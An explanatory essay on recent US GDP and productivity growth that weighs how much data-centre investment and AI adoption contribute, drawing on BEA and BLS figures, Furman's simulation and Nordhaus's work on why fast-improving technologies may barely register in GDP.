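The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives annualised growth of 4.3% for the third quarter, after 2.2% in the second. Such swings are common. Growth was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

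Output per hour in American business rose even faster, at an annual rate of 4.9%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the highest rate since 2020, but growth over the whole year was only 2.4%. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth has recovered from a slow period, but only to about its postwar average. The improvement is uneven, since output per hour in manufacturing has grown by 0.3% a year since 2019.

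The Stanford tracker shows no departure from recent growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Wages haven't risen sharply either, with hourly pay up 0.7% over the year after adjusting for consumer prices.

Labour's share of business output has changed more clearly. It fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest level since the series began in 1947, leaving 47.3% for capital and other non-labour income. If capital's share rose by almost half a percentage point a year, the pace Nordhaus used for the whole economy, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, around 2096, which is almost the same date as before the last twelve years of data were added.

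AI probably accounts for little of this shift so far. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites an estimate that AI may have lowered the labour share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points. Nordhaus warned that housing and measurement problems may explain part of the earlier rise in capital's share.

### Growth from building data centres

American companies' investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to the first official estimate (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Software investment grew by 9.6% and research and development by 7.5%.

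Much of the equipment comes from abroad. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips, only $30 million counts towards American GDP. In the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) reports that data centres also crowded out home building, which fell at an annual rate of 3.3%.

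Estimates of AI's overall effect on growth vary widely. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts the contribution in 2025 at 0.4 percentage points in the official figures, or 0.6 points after correcting for investment that the statistics miss. It also cites Goldman Sachs economists who put the net contribution at zero because imports offset the investment. At the other extreme, EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports the 1.3-point estimate of Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo.

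Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to simulate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. This method also accounts for the boom raising interest rates, which discourages other investment. Furman found that data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices on spending. Even if that 0.6% had come over just two years, it would have added only 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

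Imports matter less for GWP, because chips made in Taiwan count towards world output even if an American company buys them. But building data centres adds to growth only while spending on them keeps rising. If spending levels off, its direct contribution to growth falls to zero, and if spending drops, the contribution becomes negative. A lasting acceleration would have to come from what the data centres produce.

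### Growth from using AI

Most studies so far find that AI has had a small effect on productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reviews the evidence on investment, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity, and concludes that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but says the signs are debatable.

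Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a more optimistic view, based on a doubling of productivity growth in 2025 and an idea called the productivity J-curve. When companies adopt a major new technology, they first spend time and money retraining staff and reorganising work. Official statistics largely treat this as a cost, so measured productivity is disappointing at first. It then rises quickly in a "harvest phase", when these changes start to increase output.

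In the official figures, output per hour has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than it did between 2007 and 2019. Unless productivity growth would otherwise have slowed, AI can't have added more than that, and the whole increase only brought growth back to the postwar average.

Economists also disagree about what to expect next, partly because they use different methods. Some add up the savings on individual tasks. For example, if AI cuts costs by 30% on tasks that make up 5% of all costs, productivity rises by 1.5%, or about 0.15% a year over ten years. Others calculate how productive AI would have to become to justify what companies are spending on it, and they get much larger effects. The first method can miss new uses of AI, while the second is only reliable if investors are right about future demand.

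### Why better AI may not show up in GDP

A technology's direct contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its rate of improvement. Nordhaus illustrates this with computers, whose prices fell by about 10% a year relative to other consumer goods after 2000. Their share of spending rose from about 2.0% to 2.6% in a decade. In his simple model, this rise increases total consumption growth by only 0.06 percentage points, from 1.20% to 1.26% a year. AI could likewise improve very quickly but have too small a share of the economy to change total growth much.

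Official figures can also miss some gains or record them late. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, then raised the estimate to 2.4% a month later. It also raised its estimate for the quarter alone from 3.6% to 4.9%, a revision larger than the difference in average growth before and after 2019.

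Free or rapidly improving products are harder to correct for. In the 2015 paper, Nordhaus considered whether official statistics might understate productivity growth in consumer information technology by 10 percentage points a year. These products made up about 2.5% of GDP, so the error would lower measured growth by 0.25 points. His assumptions about the time people spend online imply that free internet services would have added roughly another 0.1 points. (The paper gives smaller totals for both, apparently because of arithmetic slips.) When businesses use a free or underpriced service, the benefit should appear in their measured output. Errors of this size could hide a mild acceleration for years, but not growth of 20% or 30%.
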